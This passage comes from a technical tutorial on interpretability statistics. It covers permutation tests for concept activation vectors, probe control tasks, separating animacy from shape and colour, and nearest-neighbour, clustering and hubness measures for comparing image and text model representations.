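*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a permutation test to compare a concept direction's score with chance. The test repeatedly shuffles the examples' labels, refits the classifier, and counts how often the resulting direction scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. If 10 of 500 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.02.

Researchers compared TCAV with their own method on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using concepts and classes that seemed unrelated: colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. They counted every significant result as a false positive. After correction for multiple tests, the false-positive rate on both pairs was 100% for TCAV with its t-test and 0% for their method.

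Their method also changes the score, however. TCAV uses the gradient at the input's own activations, while Pfau and colleagues take a step of fixed length along the direction and record whether the class probability rises. They separated the two changes for the shark textures, before correcting for multiple tests:

| Test | False positives, gradient score | False positives, step score |
|---|---|---|
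| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

The permutation test on its own only reduces the rate from 100% to 60%, so adding it to ordinary TCAV scores is unlikely to reproduce the main result.

The 0% also rests on few tests. The percentages are consistent with 15 texture tests (three textures at five layers) and 20 colour tests. Even if all 20 colour tests were independent, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The results counted as false positives may also not be false, since many aprons are white and GoogLeNet may well use that. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether they are. They mention testing an untrained network instead, where no concept can matter, but CAVs are often less accurate in such networks, so the result might not carry over to trained ones.

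A strict test can also miss real effects. If the correction covers 20 tests, the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so a result is significant only if at most one of 500 shuffles matches the real score. In layers close to the output, the test can fail because the rest of the network is almost linear, so any direction, real or shuffled, pushes the class score the same way for nearly every input. The real and shuffled TCAV scores are then all close to 0 or 1, and the p-value approaches 1. Nicolson and colleagues skip such layers because each CAV's TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1 in them.

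Not all later researchers have adopted the permutation test. Nicolson and colleagues include the work of Pfau and colleagues in their review of CAV studies but still use a t-test for their own results.

A researcher who only wants to know whether a layer encodes animacy can skip TCAV and apply the permutation test to held-out accuracy. When the labels are shuffled, all the photographs of one concept must still share a label. With 20 photographs each of 40 animals and 40 objects, shuffling the labels photograph by photograph gives accuracies very close to 50%, so even 55% would seem significant. Shuffling them concept by concept gives a wider, more realistic spread, because the classifier tends to put all 20 photographs of a heron on the same side of its boundary.

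### Control tasks and untrained networks

Language researchers call a classifier that reads a property from activations a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no connection with meaning or grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They define

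selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, in ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they used a network whose context-processing layers had random weights but which still took ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
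| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, random context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on random labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear classifiers. But linear probes also memorise a lot. A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the random network (96.6 against 96.3), and only selectivity separates the two clearly. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relies much more on word identity in the random network.

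*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one memorises the labels and guesses the most frequent label for new words, so the task is not much like the linguistic task it is meant to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, though another test in the same paper gave the opposite result. The paper also questions the assumption that representations cannot contain the control task's answers. If a vector identifies the word, it also contains enough to look up that word's random label. Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes.

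An untrained network is a particularly useful baseline for colour. The average redness of a picture is a linear function of its pixel values, so a linear classifier can separate red pictures from blue ones before any layer has processed them. Random layers will preserve much of this information. High accuracy for colour in an image model may therefore reflect the input more than anything the model learned. In an untrained text model, the activations differ from word to word, but nothing connects "ladybird" with "cricket ball" as names of red things. Because the two baselines are so different, equal accuracies for colour would not mean that the two models had learned equally much about it.

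### New concepts rather than new images

Researchers can keep memorisation from raising a classifier's score by testing it on concepts it has never seen. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible score on a control task is the share of test items whose word also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If every test concept is new, the best expected score on the control task is chance.

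Suppose again that there are 80 concepts with 20 photographs each. If a researcher fits the direction on 15 photographs of every concept and tests it on the other five, a classifier can do well by learning that herons and dogs go on one side and hammers and chairs on the other. It can do this even if the concepts are labelled at random, provided that each concept forms a tight cluster and the layer has at least 79 dimensions. If the researcher instead fits on 60 concepts and tests on the remaining 20, the classifier has to sort concepts that were not in the fitting data, such as herons.

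If the 400 test photographs show only 20 new concepts, they provide only about 20 independent pieces of evidence. If the direction classifies 14 of the 20 concepts correctly, guessing would do at least as well 5.8% of the time. For 16 concepts, the figure is 0.6%. Repeating the procedure with other concepts left out gives a steadier estimate. Close relatives such as "heron" and "stork", or "heron" and "herons" in text, should be either both in the training set or both in the test set. Leaving out all birds at once makes the test harder.

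Success on new concepts shows that the direction applies beyond the examples used to fit it. It doesn't show that the direction stands for animacy, because most new animals also have faces, limbs and fur. (A map between two spaces needs the same kind of split.)

### Separating animacy from shape and colour

Images of animals and objects differ in outline, texture and background, and text about them uses different verbs. A classifier can use any of these differences to separate the two. A quick check is to sort new images by their score on the direction and look at the highest and lowest. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example images of CEOs included suits and ties.

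A small invented model shows how badly this can go wrong. Let an item's activation be

x = a u + s v,

where a is +1 for animals and −1 for tools, and s is +1 for compact things and −1 for long ones. The animacy vector u has length 1, the shape vector v has length 3, and they are at right angles. If 80% of the animals are compact and 80% of the tools are long, s averages 0.6 for animals and −0.6 for tools, and the mean difference is 2u + 1.2v. Its cosine with u is only 0.49.

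This direction mostly measures shape, even though it sorts 80% of items correctly by animacy, including new ones. A snake scores 2 − 10.8 = −8.8, well inside the tool half, and every compact tool lands among the animals. A classifier normal can partly discount shape, because one item in five breaks the link between shape and animacy. Without snakes and compact tools in the data, no fitting method could tell the two properties apart.

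The remedy is a crossed item set, in which each property occurs equally often with every value of the others:

| Shape | Typical colour | Animal | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Red | corn snake | lipstick |
| Long | Yellow | banana slug | pencil |
| Round | Red | ladybird | cricket ball |
| Round | Yellow | chick | tennis ball |

If the properties add up as in the model, subtracting the average object from the average animal leaves exactly 2u, because shape and colour cancel. The same eight items give a shape direction (long minus round) and a colour direction (red minus yellow). Their colours are typical enough that a researcher can use their names for the text model and photographs for the image model. A real set needs many items for each combination of animacy, shape and colour. When these are hard to find, a researcher can fit the animacy direction on a large ordinary collection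 and keep the crossed items for testing. A stricter test is to fit the direction on long things only and test it on round ones.

Pairing every shape with every colour doesn't remove other differences between the examples. In photographs, plain backgrounds reduce these differences. In text, putting every word into the same sentences, such as "She drew a picture of the ___", stops the neighbouring words from indicating the category, but the model's vector for "slug" still reflects everything it learned about the word in training.

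Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, because activity in human visual cortex also separates animals from inanimate objects. *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex* (Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, 2016) used four sets of four objects. The objects in each set had roughly the same shape, but only two of them were animate. For example, a snake was matched with a rope. All the pictures were grey, on a grey background, with matched brightness and contrast.

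They also tested whether the matching had worked. Other participants searched for one odd picture among 15 identical ones, and a slower search meant that the two objects looked more alike. Animals looked no more like each other than like the objects in their set. Further searches used only outlines or only patches of texture. A weighted average of three-quarters outline similarity and one-quarter texture similarity predicted overall similarity almost as well as the noise in the data allowed.

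They then modelled how differently the brain responded to each pair of objects i and j:

brain(i, j) = b₀ + b₁ visual(i, j) + b₂ category(i, j),

where category(i, j) is 1 if one object is animate and the other is not, and 0 otherwise. In several brain regions, category still predicted the response after visual dissimilarity had taken its share. The same regression works for a neural network if distances between activations replace the brain responses.

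The result depended on the instrument, though. Proklova and colleagues had used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small regions of the brain. *Disentangling the representations of object shape and object category in the brain* (Proklova, 2017) also used MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head, and found no category information in the MEG data after regressing out visual properties. *MEG sensor patterns reflect perceptual but not categorical similarity* (Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, 2019) reports a version of this experiment. A measurement that blurs many brain regions together can miss a category signal that exists in some of them, and averaging a network's activations over positions might hide a category signal in the same way.

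A linear classifier can also separate animals from objects when "animal" is not a natural group in the representation. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure...*, a study of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, reports that clustering without labels mixed animate and inanimate objects, yet Fisher's linear discriminant separated them better than chance. The paper's explanation is that four-limbed animals and faces each form a compact group, and in a space with many dimensions one boundary can put both groups on the same side. An animacy direction fitted mainly on mammals could work the same way, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for insects, fish and snakes.

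Thorat et al. (2019) point out that even a graded scale from less to more animate could reflect how easily people recognise something as an animal by sight, since a cat looks more like a typical animal than a stingray does. Things that look alive but aren't can help separate animacy from appearance. *A humanness dimension to visual object coding in the brain* describes a picture set that includes robots and toy animals. If an image model places a teddy bear with the dogs and a text model places it with the chairs, their "animacy" directions probably measure different things.

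When crossing isn't possible, a control task can account for the known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a language model's internal state, copied from one point in its reasoning, will help it answer correctly. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

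The equivalent for animacy is to shuffle the animacy labels separately among long things and among compact things. In the invented model above, a classifier could still score 80% on the shuffled labels by using shape alone, so only accuracy above 80% would be evidence that the direction stands for animacy.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if examples of the second concept also score higher along it than examples without that concept. To study this, they made a dataset called Elements, in which each image contains four objects with a chosen colour, shape and texture. They trained a small image network on each of three versions:

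| Version | Link between red and triangle | Cosine between the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | None: all combinations are equally likely | No positive association |
| E₂ | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Small and positive |
| E₃ | All red things are triangles, and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

The network seems to merge two concepts that always occur together, but the two CAVs may be similar because the examples used to fit them also changed. A positive example for red contains four red objects, in shapes that occur in the dataset. In E₃ these can only be red triangles, which are also the only possible examples for "triangle". The two directions would therefore nearly coincide in any network, even one that represents colour and shape separately. Testing whether the E₃ network merges the concepts would require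 showing it red circles and blue triangles, which it has never seen.

Nicolson and colleagues also found negative cosines between different colours, and suggest that the network has learned that a red object cannot also be blue. But mean differences for a set of colours tend to have negative cosines in any network, by the formula −1/(k − 1) given earlier. The formula also fits their observation that the cosines were less negative in the version with more colours.

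Entanglement also produced a misleading TCAV score. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, and only those two concepts scored high across several layers in the network trained on E₁, but red also scored high in the network trained on E₂. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the E₂ network used red, because it correctly recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

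That evidence is weaker than it looks. Every red item in E₂ is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. Testing the network on a red striped square would show whether it does this. If it classified the square as a striped triangle, the high score for red would be correct.

Nobody controls the links between concepts in natural photographs, but the cosines between concept directions can still reveal problems. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the direction for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for bicycle, road and hedge. Many of the hedge examples showed hedges next to a path or road. Before relying on an animacy direction, a researcher can compute its cosines with the directions for fur, roundness and greenery in the same layer. A high cosine is a reason to build a crossed set, although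 it doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the examples or the model.

### Disagreement between layers

TCAV can produce opposite results for the same concept in different layers, even when classifiers detect the concept accurately in every layer. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" raised the class score in one layer and lowered it in the next. Shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. In the ImageNet network, stripes raised the scores of tiger and leopard in a late layer but seemed to have no effect in earlier ones, although the classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate throughout.

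They measured how often this happens with a consistency score:

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|,

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the average for random CAVs. If six of eight layers are above it, the consistency is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, compared with 0.27 for eight coin flips. Most results therefore agree across layers, but 23% of the concept and class pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less.

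This is partly because CAVs from two layers don't have equivalent effects. Many networks pass activations through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves it at 0. So the effect of moving along a direction depends on the input.

The direction may also stand for something different in each layer. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly activate the direction for "car". Images from earlier layers showed many box-like objects but nothing recognisable as a car, while those from later layers showed whole sections of cars. A researcher who finds matching "car" directions in an image model and a text model should therefore check that the image layer encodes more than box-like shapes.

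### Steering and removing a direction

The checks so far cover only what a classifier can read from the activations. Researchers test whether a direction affects the network's behaviour by intervening on the activations, either steering along the direction or removing it.

Pfau and colleagues tested steering against a known answer. They raised the contrast of all the cancerous images in a set of lymph-node tissue images, then trained an image network to detect cancer in the set, so that it would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. Steering along the contrast direction ranked pairs of images by this sensitivity correctly 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV's gradient, which is slightly below chance. The gradient's accuracy was 68 to 70% at three other layers, so the choice of layer partly explains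 its poor result, but steering was more accurate at all four.

Steering worked less well for textures, ranking only 64% of pairs correctly in pictures of clothes with altered patterns. When Pfau and colleagues compared activations before and after the change of pattern, the best single direction captured between 24% and 44% of the difference, depending on the layer. For changes in contrast, it captured up to 84%. If changing a property moves the activations of different items in different directions, no CAV can represent that property well.

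The same check is possible for colour, because software can recolour a photograph without changing the shapes in it. It is harder for shape and hardest for animacy, where there is no edited photograph to compare with.

Without such a comparison, steering can show that the network's later layers respond to the direction, but it cannot confirm the label. In the invented model with snakes and tools, adding 2u + 1.2v would probably raise the scores of animal classes, because most animals are compact. Large steps can also produce activations unlike those the network normally computes. Researchers can at least compare the effect with those of steps of the same length along random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels. These precautions also apply to vision-language models, which researchers have steered too.

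To remove a direction v of length one, subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a · v)v.

If the network confuses animals with objects after v is removed, but not after a random direction is removed, it was relying on something that v carries. If removing v changes nothing, the network may still use animacy, because the information can survive in other directions. In the earlier brightness example, a new classifier could still reach 68% accuracy after the classifier normal was removed, but only chance accuracy after the mean difference was removed.

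Removing v is more informative when the test items cross animacy with shape. If v stands for animacy, removing it should make it harder for the model to tell snakes from ropes, but not long things from round ones. If the model gets worse at both, v was partly a shape direction. Like TCAV, this test needs a model output to measure, and if a researcher has to add a task to get one, the result partly depends on that task.

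## Measuring which items lie near each other

A concept direction represents one property, while an item's nearest neighbours depend on all the coordinates. The neighbours therefore reflect whichever properties contribute most to the distances between items.

### Preparing the vectors

The researcher starts with a gallery, which is the list of items to search for neighbours, and one vector per item in each space. Here too, the results depend on the layer and on how token vectors are pooled into one. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, looked up the 20 nearest vocabulary entries to words such as "car" and "ocean" in the first-layer vectors of PaliGemma, a model that takes images and text. They found spelling variants and then meaningless word fragments, but no synonyms. Huh and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each caption because the last token showed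 no strong agreement with image models. As with concept directions, it is safer to make these choices on items that are not used in the final comparison.

The next step is centring, which means subtracting the gallery's average vector from every vector. Without it, the vectors may all point in nearly the same direction, crowded into a narrow cone. Suppose a model encodes animacy in its first coordinate, but on top of a constant offset of 10:

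| Item | Raw vector | Centred vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (12, 1) | (2, 1) |
| snake | (12, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| teddy bear | (8, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| chair | (8, −1.5) | (−2, −1.5) |

The raw cosine of dog with teddy bear is 0.999, and with snake 0.992, so dog's nearest neighbour is the teddy bear. After centring, the cosine with teddy bear is −0.6 and with snake 0.76, so the nearest neighbour is the snake. Before centring, the offset meant that differences in the first coordinate had almost no effect on the cosine. Centring does not change the ordinary distance between vectors, because it moves them all equally.

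Models that hold images and text in one space need a separate average for each modality. The two often occupy separate cones, as Shanbhag and colleagues note, so subtracting a joint average would leave the vectors within each cone crowded together.

The researcher then divides each centred vector by its length, after which cosine and ordinary distance rank neighbours identically. A few extreme coordinates can still dominate the result, so Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile. Koepke and colleagues do this after normalising, which can leave the lengths slightly unequal, so the two distances may no longer rank neighbours identically. Their formula also omits centring, whereas *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* centres by default. These differences can change the score for the same two models.

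### Neighbour purity and the mutual score

Let N(i) be the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in one space, not counting i itself, and let yᵢ be the item's label, such as "animal". Neighbour purity is the average share of neighbours with the same label:

purity = (1/n) Σᵢ |{j in N(i) : yⱼ = yᵢ}| / k.

For two spaces X and Y, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between each item's two neighbour lists:

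mutual score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

If the spaces are unrelated, item i's list in Y is a random choice of k from the other n − 1 items. Each of its k neighbours in X is then in that list with probability k/(n − 1), which is therefore the expected score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for independent spaces, provided that ties in distance are broken at random. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, though the score still varies around its expected value. (The next section deals with that variation and with the size of the gallery.)

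The chance value of purity depends on how common each label is. If n_c of the n items carry label c, the chance value is Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (n(n − 1)). With 90 objects and 10 animals, this is 0.82, so an overall purity of 0.82 would be no better than chance. For the animals alone, the chance value is 9/99 = 0.09, which is a good reason to report purity separately for each label.

Repeated concepts inflate purity much more. If the gallery has 20 photographs of each concept and k is 10, all the neighbours of a heron photograph may be other herons. Purity for animacy could then be 1 even in a model that doesn't group animals together. To avoid this, researchers can use one averaged vector per concept or exclude photographs of the same concept from the search.

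Huh and colleagues chose the mutual score over measures that compare all pairwise similarities because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The score also ignores the order of neighbours within each list.

### A lobster between the animals and the red things

Here are the two nearest neighbours of six items in an invented image model and an invented text model. The lobster is cooked, so it is red, like the tomato and the fire engine.

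| Item | Image neighbours | Text neighbours | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat, lobster | cat, lobster | 2 |
| cat | dog, lobster | dog, lobster | 2 |
| lobster | tomato, fire engine | tomato, cat | 1 |
| tomato | lobster, fire engine | lobster, cat | 1 |
| fire engine | lorry, tomato | lorry, dog | 1 |
| lorry | fire engine, dog | fire engine, dog | 2 |

The lists share 9 of 12 neighbours, so the mutual score is 0.75, against a chance value of 2/5 = 0.40. Purity can be computed for animacy (dog, cat and lobster against the rest) and for redness:

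| Label | Purity, images | Purity, text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or object | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Red or not red | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

In the image model, both of the lobster's neighbours are inanimate red objects, so it contributes 0 to the purity for animacy and 1 to the purity for redness. The dog and the cat still have the lobster as a neighbour, because neighbour relations need not be mutual. In the text model, the lobster's neighbours are one red object and one animal.

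Both models put the tomato next to the lobster. In the image model, this is presumably because both are red. In the text model, it may be because both are food, since redness has almost no influence on the other text neighbours. The mutual score counts this as agreement even if the reasons differ.

Purity above chance doesn't show that the label organises the space, either. Of the ten ways to divide the six items into two groups of three, animacy and redness tie for the highest purity among the image neighbours. Among the text neighbours, the split with the highest purity, 0.75, puts cat, lobster and tomato in one group and dog, fire engine and lorry in the other. This split might separate things found in a kitchen from things found in the street, and a researcher who had labelled only animacy would miss it.

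Other neighbour scores can rate the same lists differently. Cycle-kNN counts an item as consistent if at least one of its text neighbours has that item among its own image neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes this as stricter than the mutual score. But all six items pass here, giving a score of 1, because each item needs only one such neighbour.

### Clusters

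Clustering algorithms divide the whole gallery into groups, which neighbour lists don't do. They need actual positions. The following coordinates give exactly the image neighbours in the example, using ordinary distance:

dog (−3, 6), cat (−3, 7), lobster (1, 4), tomato (2, 2), fire engine (0, 0), lorry (−4, 0).

Hierarchical clustering starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. One common rule, average linkage, measures the distance between two clusters as the average distance over all pairs with one item from each cluster. Here it joins dog with cat (distance 1), then lobster with tomato (2.2), then adds the fire engine to those two (3.5) and the lorry to those three (5.6). Stopping at two clusters puts the dog and cat in one and the lobster with the objects in the other.

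With k-means, the researcher fixes the number of clusters (the k in its name has nothing to do with the number of neighbours). The algorithm starts from guessed centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round reduces the sum of squared distances to the centres or leaves it the same, but the algorithm can stop at a division that is not the best one. The six items have at least three stopping points:

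| Two clusters | Sum of squared distances | Average silhouette | Adjusted Rand index with animacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets / everything else | 32.3 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Animals / objects | 36.7 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Red / not red | 39.3 | 0.35 | −0.11 |

A researcher who ran k-means once could report either that the model separates animals from objects or that it groups things by colour, depending on the starting points. Running it from many starting points and keeping the clustering with the lowest within-cluster sum of squares would give the cluster of pets.

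The silhouette measures how well an item fits its cluster:

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the item's average distance to the others in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1. The lobster scores −0.10 when clustered with the animals and 0.40 with the red things. The silhouette requires no labels, so it can help in choosing the number of clusters, but it favours compact, well-separated groups.

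The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of dividing the same items. Let T be the number of pairs of items, A and B the numbers of pairs that each division puts together, and S the number that both put together. Then

ARI = (S − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T).

AB/T is the value of S expected by chance, so the index averages 0 for random divisions with the same cluster sizes and is 1 for identical ones. For the pets against animacy, T = 15, A = 7, B = 6 and S = 4, which gives (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The unadjusted index is the share of pairs that are together in both divisions or apart in both. Here it is 10/15 = 0.67, which overstates the agreement because it includes matches expected by chance.

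The index can also compare image clusters with text clusters, without any labels. Suppose that clustering the text space gives the kitchen and street groups. Comparing this grouping with the pets division gives an index of −0.22, worse than chance, although the two models share three-quarters of their neighbours. A small change in position can move an item near the edge of one cluster into another, which changes whether it is grouped with each item in both clusters. Disagreement between clusters is therefore weak evidence that neighbourhoods differ, especially if the researcher has tried only one number of clusters.

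### Two-dimensional plots

Papers often show clusters as coloured dots in a two-dimensional plot, which requires reducing hundreds or thousands of coordinates to two. Each reduction method loses different information. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions along which the vectors vary most. If animacy accounts for only 1% of the variance, animate and inanimate items may overlap completely in the plot even though a flat boundary separates them in the full space.

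Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together. In their plots, the sizes of groups and the gaps between them mean little, and both can change with the settings or the random starting point. Some distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points can be equally far apart on a page, while 301 can be in 300 dimensions. If 100 items all differ from each other about equally, the plot must still put some closer together than others, and these can look like clusters.

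Adding a dimension reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Huh and colleagues plotted a language model's colour words in the three-dimensional layout that best matched the distances between them. They then rotated, scaled and flipped the layout to line it up with a map of human colour perception. Rotating and flipping are harmless because a layout's orientation is arbitrary, but the plot doesn't show how much the layout distorts the original distances. A plot is useful for spotting odd items such as the lobster, but purity and the mutual score should be computed in the full space.

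### Hubs

In spaces with many dimensions, a few items, called hubs, are often neighbours of a large part of the gallery. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always five, but the distribution becomes lopsided as dimensions are added. For normally distributed coordinates and Euclidean distance, its skewness (zero for a symmetric distribution) was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

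This happens because distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25, and none is below 20. A point at the exact average of the data would be only about √300 ≈ 17 from a typical point, so it would be the nearest neighbour of almost everything without resembling any of it. In a real gallery, a bland photograph or a generic caption might be such a point. A little noise can also change which points are nearest, according to the paper, so it is worth repeating the search with a different photograph or caption for each concept.

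Real data vary along fewer directions than they have coordinates, which makes hubs less extreme. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated number of directions along which the data vary. Hubs tended to lie near the centre of their own cluster rather than the centre of all the data.

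Hubs affect both neighbour scores. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a paper on software for measuring and reducing hubs, notes that they spread their labels too widely, while "antihubs" are never among another item's nearest neighbours. If the main hub is a dog, purity rises for animals and falls for objects. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) also lists poor clustering as a consequence of hubs.

For the mutual score, hubs set a limit. Suppose item j appears in c_X(j) neighbour lists in one space and c_Y(j) in the other. The two spaces can share it as a neighbour at most min(c_X(j), c_Y(j)) times, so

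mutual score ≤ (1/(nk)) Σⱼ min(c_X(j), c_Y(j)).

In the six-item example, the cat appears in one image list and three text lists, while the fire engine appears in three image lists and one text list. Adding up the smaller of each item's two counts gives 9/12 = 0.75. This equals the score, so the two models agree as much as these counts allow.

Hubs can also raise the score. If the same ten items were the nearest neighbours of everything in both spaces, the mutual score for k = 10 would be close to 1, even though the lists would contain almost no information about any particular item. Comparing this score with the score for shuffled pairings would not detect the effect, because shuffling also separates each hub from its counterpart. A researcher can check for it by listing the most frequent neighbours in each space and recomputing the score without them.

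The simplest remedy for hubs is centring, which moves the average to the origin. *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs* (Suzuki, Hara and colleagues, 2013) proposed it for similarities based on the dot product. After centring, no item has a high dot product with everything merely because it points towards the average. Radovanović and colleagues found that, as an exception, normally distributed points produced no marked hubs when compared by cosine, probably because such points are already centred.

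*Localized centering*, by Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, reports that large samples produce a different kind of hub that centring fails to remove, and proposes an extension that handles both kinds. Another method, mutual proximity, counts two items as close only if each is closer to the other than most items are. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied an approximate version to embeddings of descriptions of piano playing. With four neighbours, skewness fell from 1.09 to 0.52 in CLAP, a model of sound and text, but only from 0.99 to 0.88 in the text model ADA. The correction also worsened some results for small neighbourhoods, so it is best to report scores both with and without it.

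### An axis without neighbours, and neighbours without an axis

Two models can share a perfect animacy axis and still have almost unrelated neighbourhoods. Suppose the first coordinate in both spaces is +1 for animals and −1 for objects, so the direction (1, 0, …, 0) separates the two groups without error in both. Each space also has 100 other coordinates with variance 1, which are unrelated to animacy and to the other space.

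An animal and an object differ by 2 in the first coordinate, which adds 4 to their squared distance. The other coordinates contribute 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 28, so they largely determine which items are nearest. In a gallery of 500 animals and 500 objects with k = 10, only about six in ten neighbours would share an item's label, and the average silhouette for animals against objects would be about 0.01. The mutual score would stay within about a tenth of a percentage point of its chance value of 1%, so a low mutual score is not evidence against a shared axis.

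Two models can also give every item the same neighbours but arrange the groups of items differently. Suppose both models have the same three tight groups, with the items arranged in the same way inside each group. In the image space, the groups lie in a row, with tools at (−10, 0), animals at (0, 0) and vehicles at (10, 0). In the text space, the animals are at (0, 10) instead, so the groups form a triangle. As long as k is smaller than the number of items in each group, every item has the same neighbours in both spaces, so the mutual score and the purity for animacy are both 1.

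In the text space, a flat boundary halfway up the triangle separates the animals from all the objects. No flat boundary can do this in the image space, because the animals are between the tools and the vehicles. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* states the general principle that matching the full geometry of two spaces preserves neighbourhoods, but the converse is false.

Three groups are unlikely to lie exactly in a row in a space with thousands of dimensions, so both models will usually have some direction that separates the animals. The more common problem is that neighbour lists don't show where distant groups lie relative to each other. Mammals, birds, tools and vehicles could each form the same tight group in both models, yet a linear map fitted on the mammals and tools might send the birds to the object side of the text space.

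## Telling real neighbourhood agreement from chance and from broad categories

Two models can get a mutual nearest-neighbour score above zero by chance or because they share only broad categories. With 1,024 items and k = 10, two unrelated models score about 0.01. Two models that sort the items into the same 14 equal groups, but agree on nothing within them, score about 0.14. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* provides a way to rule out chance. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery to test whether models agree on more than broad categories. The two studies reach different conclusions about what image and text models share.

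### Shuffling the pairs

The calibration in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* works with any similarity score and has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairing of images and captions.
2. Give every image a random caption from the set and recompute the score. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the real one. The critical value τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1) from the bottom, rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
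4. Rescale the real score, so that τ becomes 0 and the highest possible score, s_max, stays where it is:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0).

Shuffling leaves each space unchanged, including its clusters and hubs, and removes only the link between the two. For an observed score s and K shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at or above s) / (K + 1). The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles. These take little compute for the mutual score, because only the pairing changes and the neighbour lists can be reused.

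For 1,024 items and k = 10, the shuffled mutual scores average 10/1,023 = 0.0098. If the items' overlaps vary independently, the standard deviation is about 0.001 and the critical value is about 0.0114. A raw score of 0.135 then becomes (0.135 − 0.0114)/(1 − 0.0114) = 0.125, so calibration lowers it only slightly. The correction can be much larger for measures that compare all pairs of items.

### Why wide layers raise global scores

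The most common of these global measures is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let G_X(i, j) be the dot product of items i and j in the image space after centring, and G_Y(i, j) the same in the text space. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ G_X(i, j) G_Y(i, j) / √(Σᵢⱼ G_X(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ G_Y(i, j)²).

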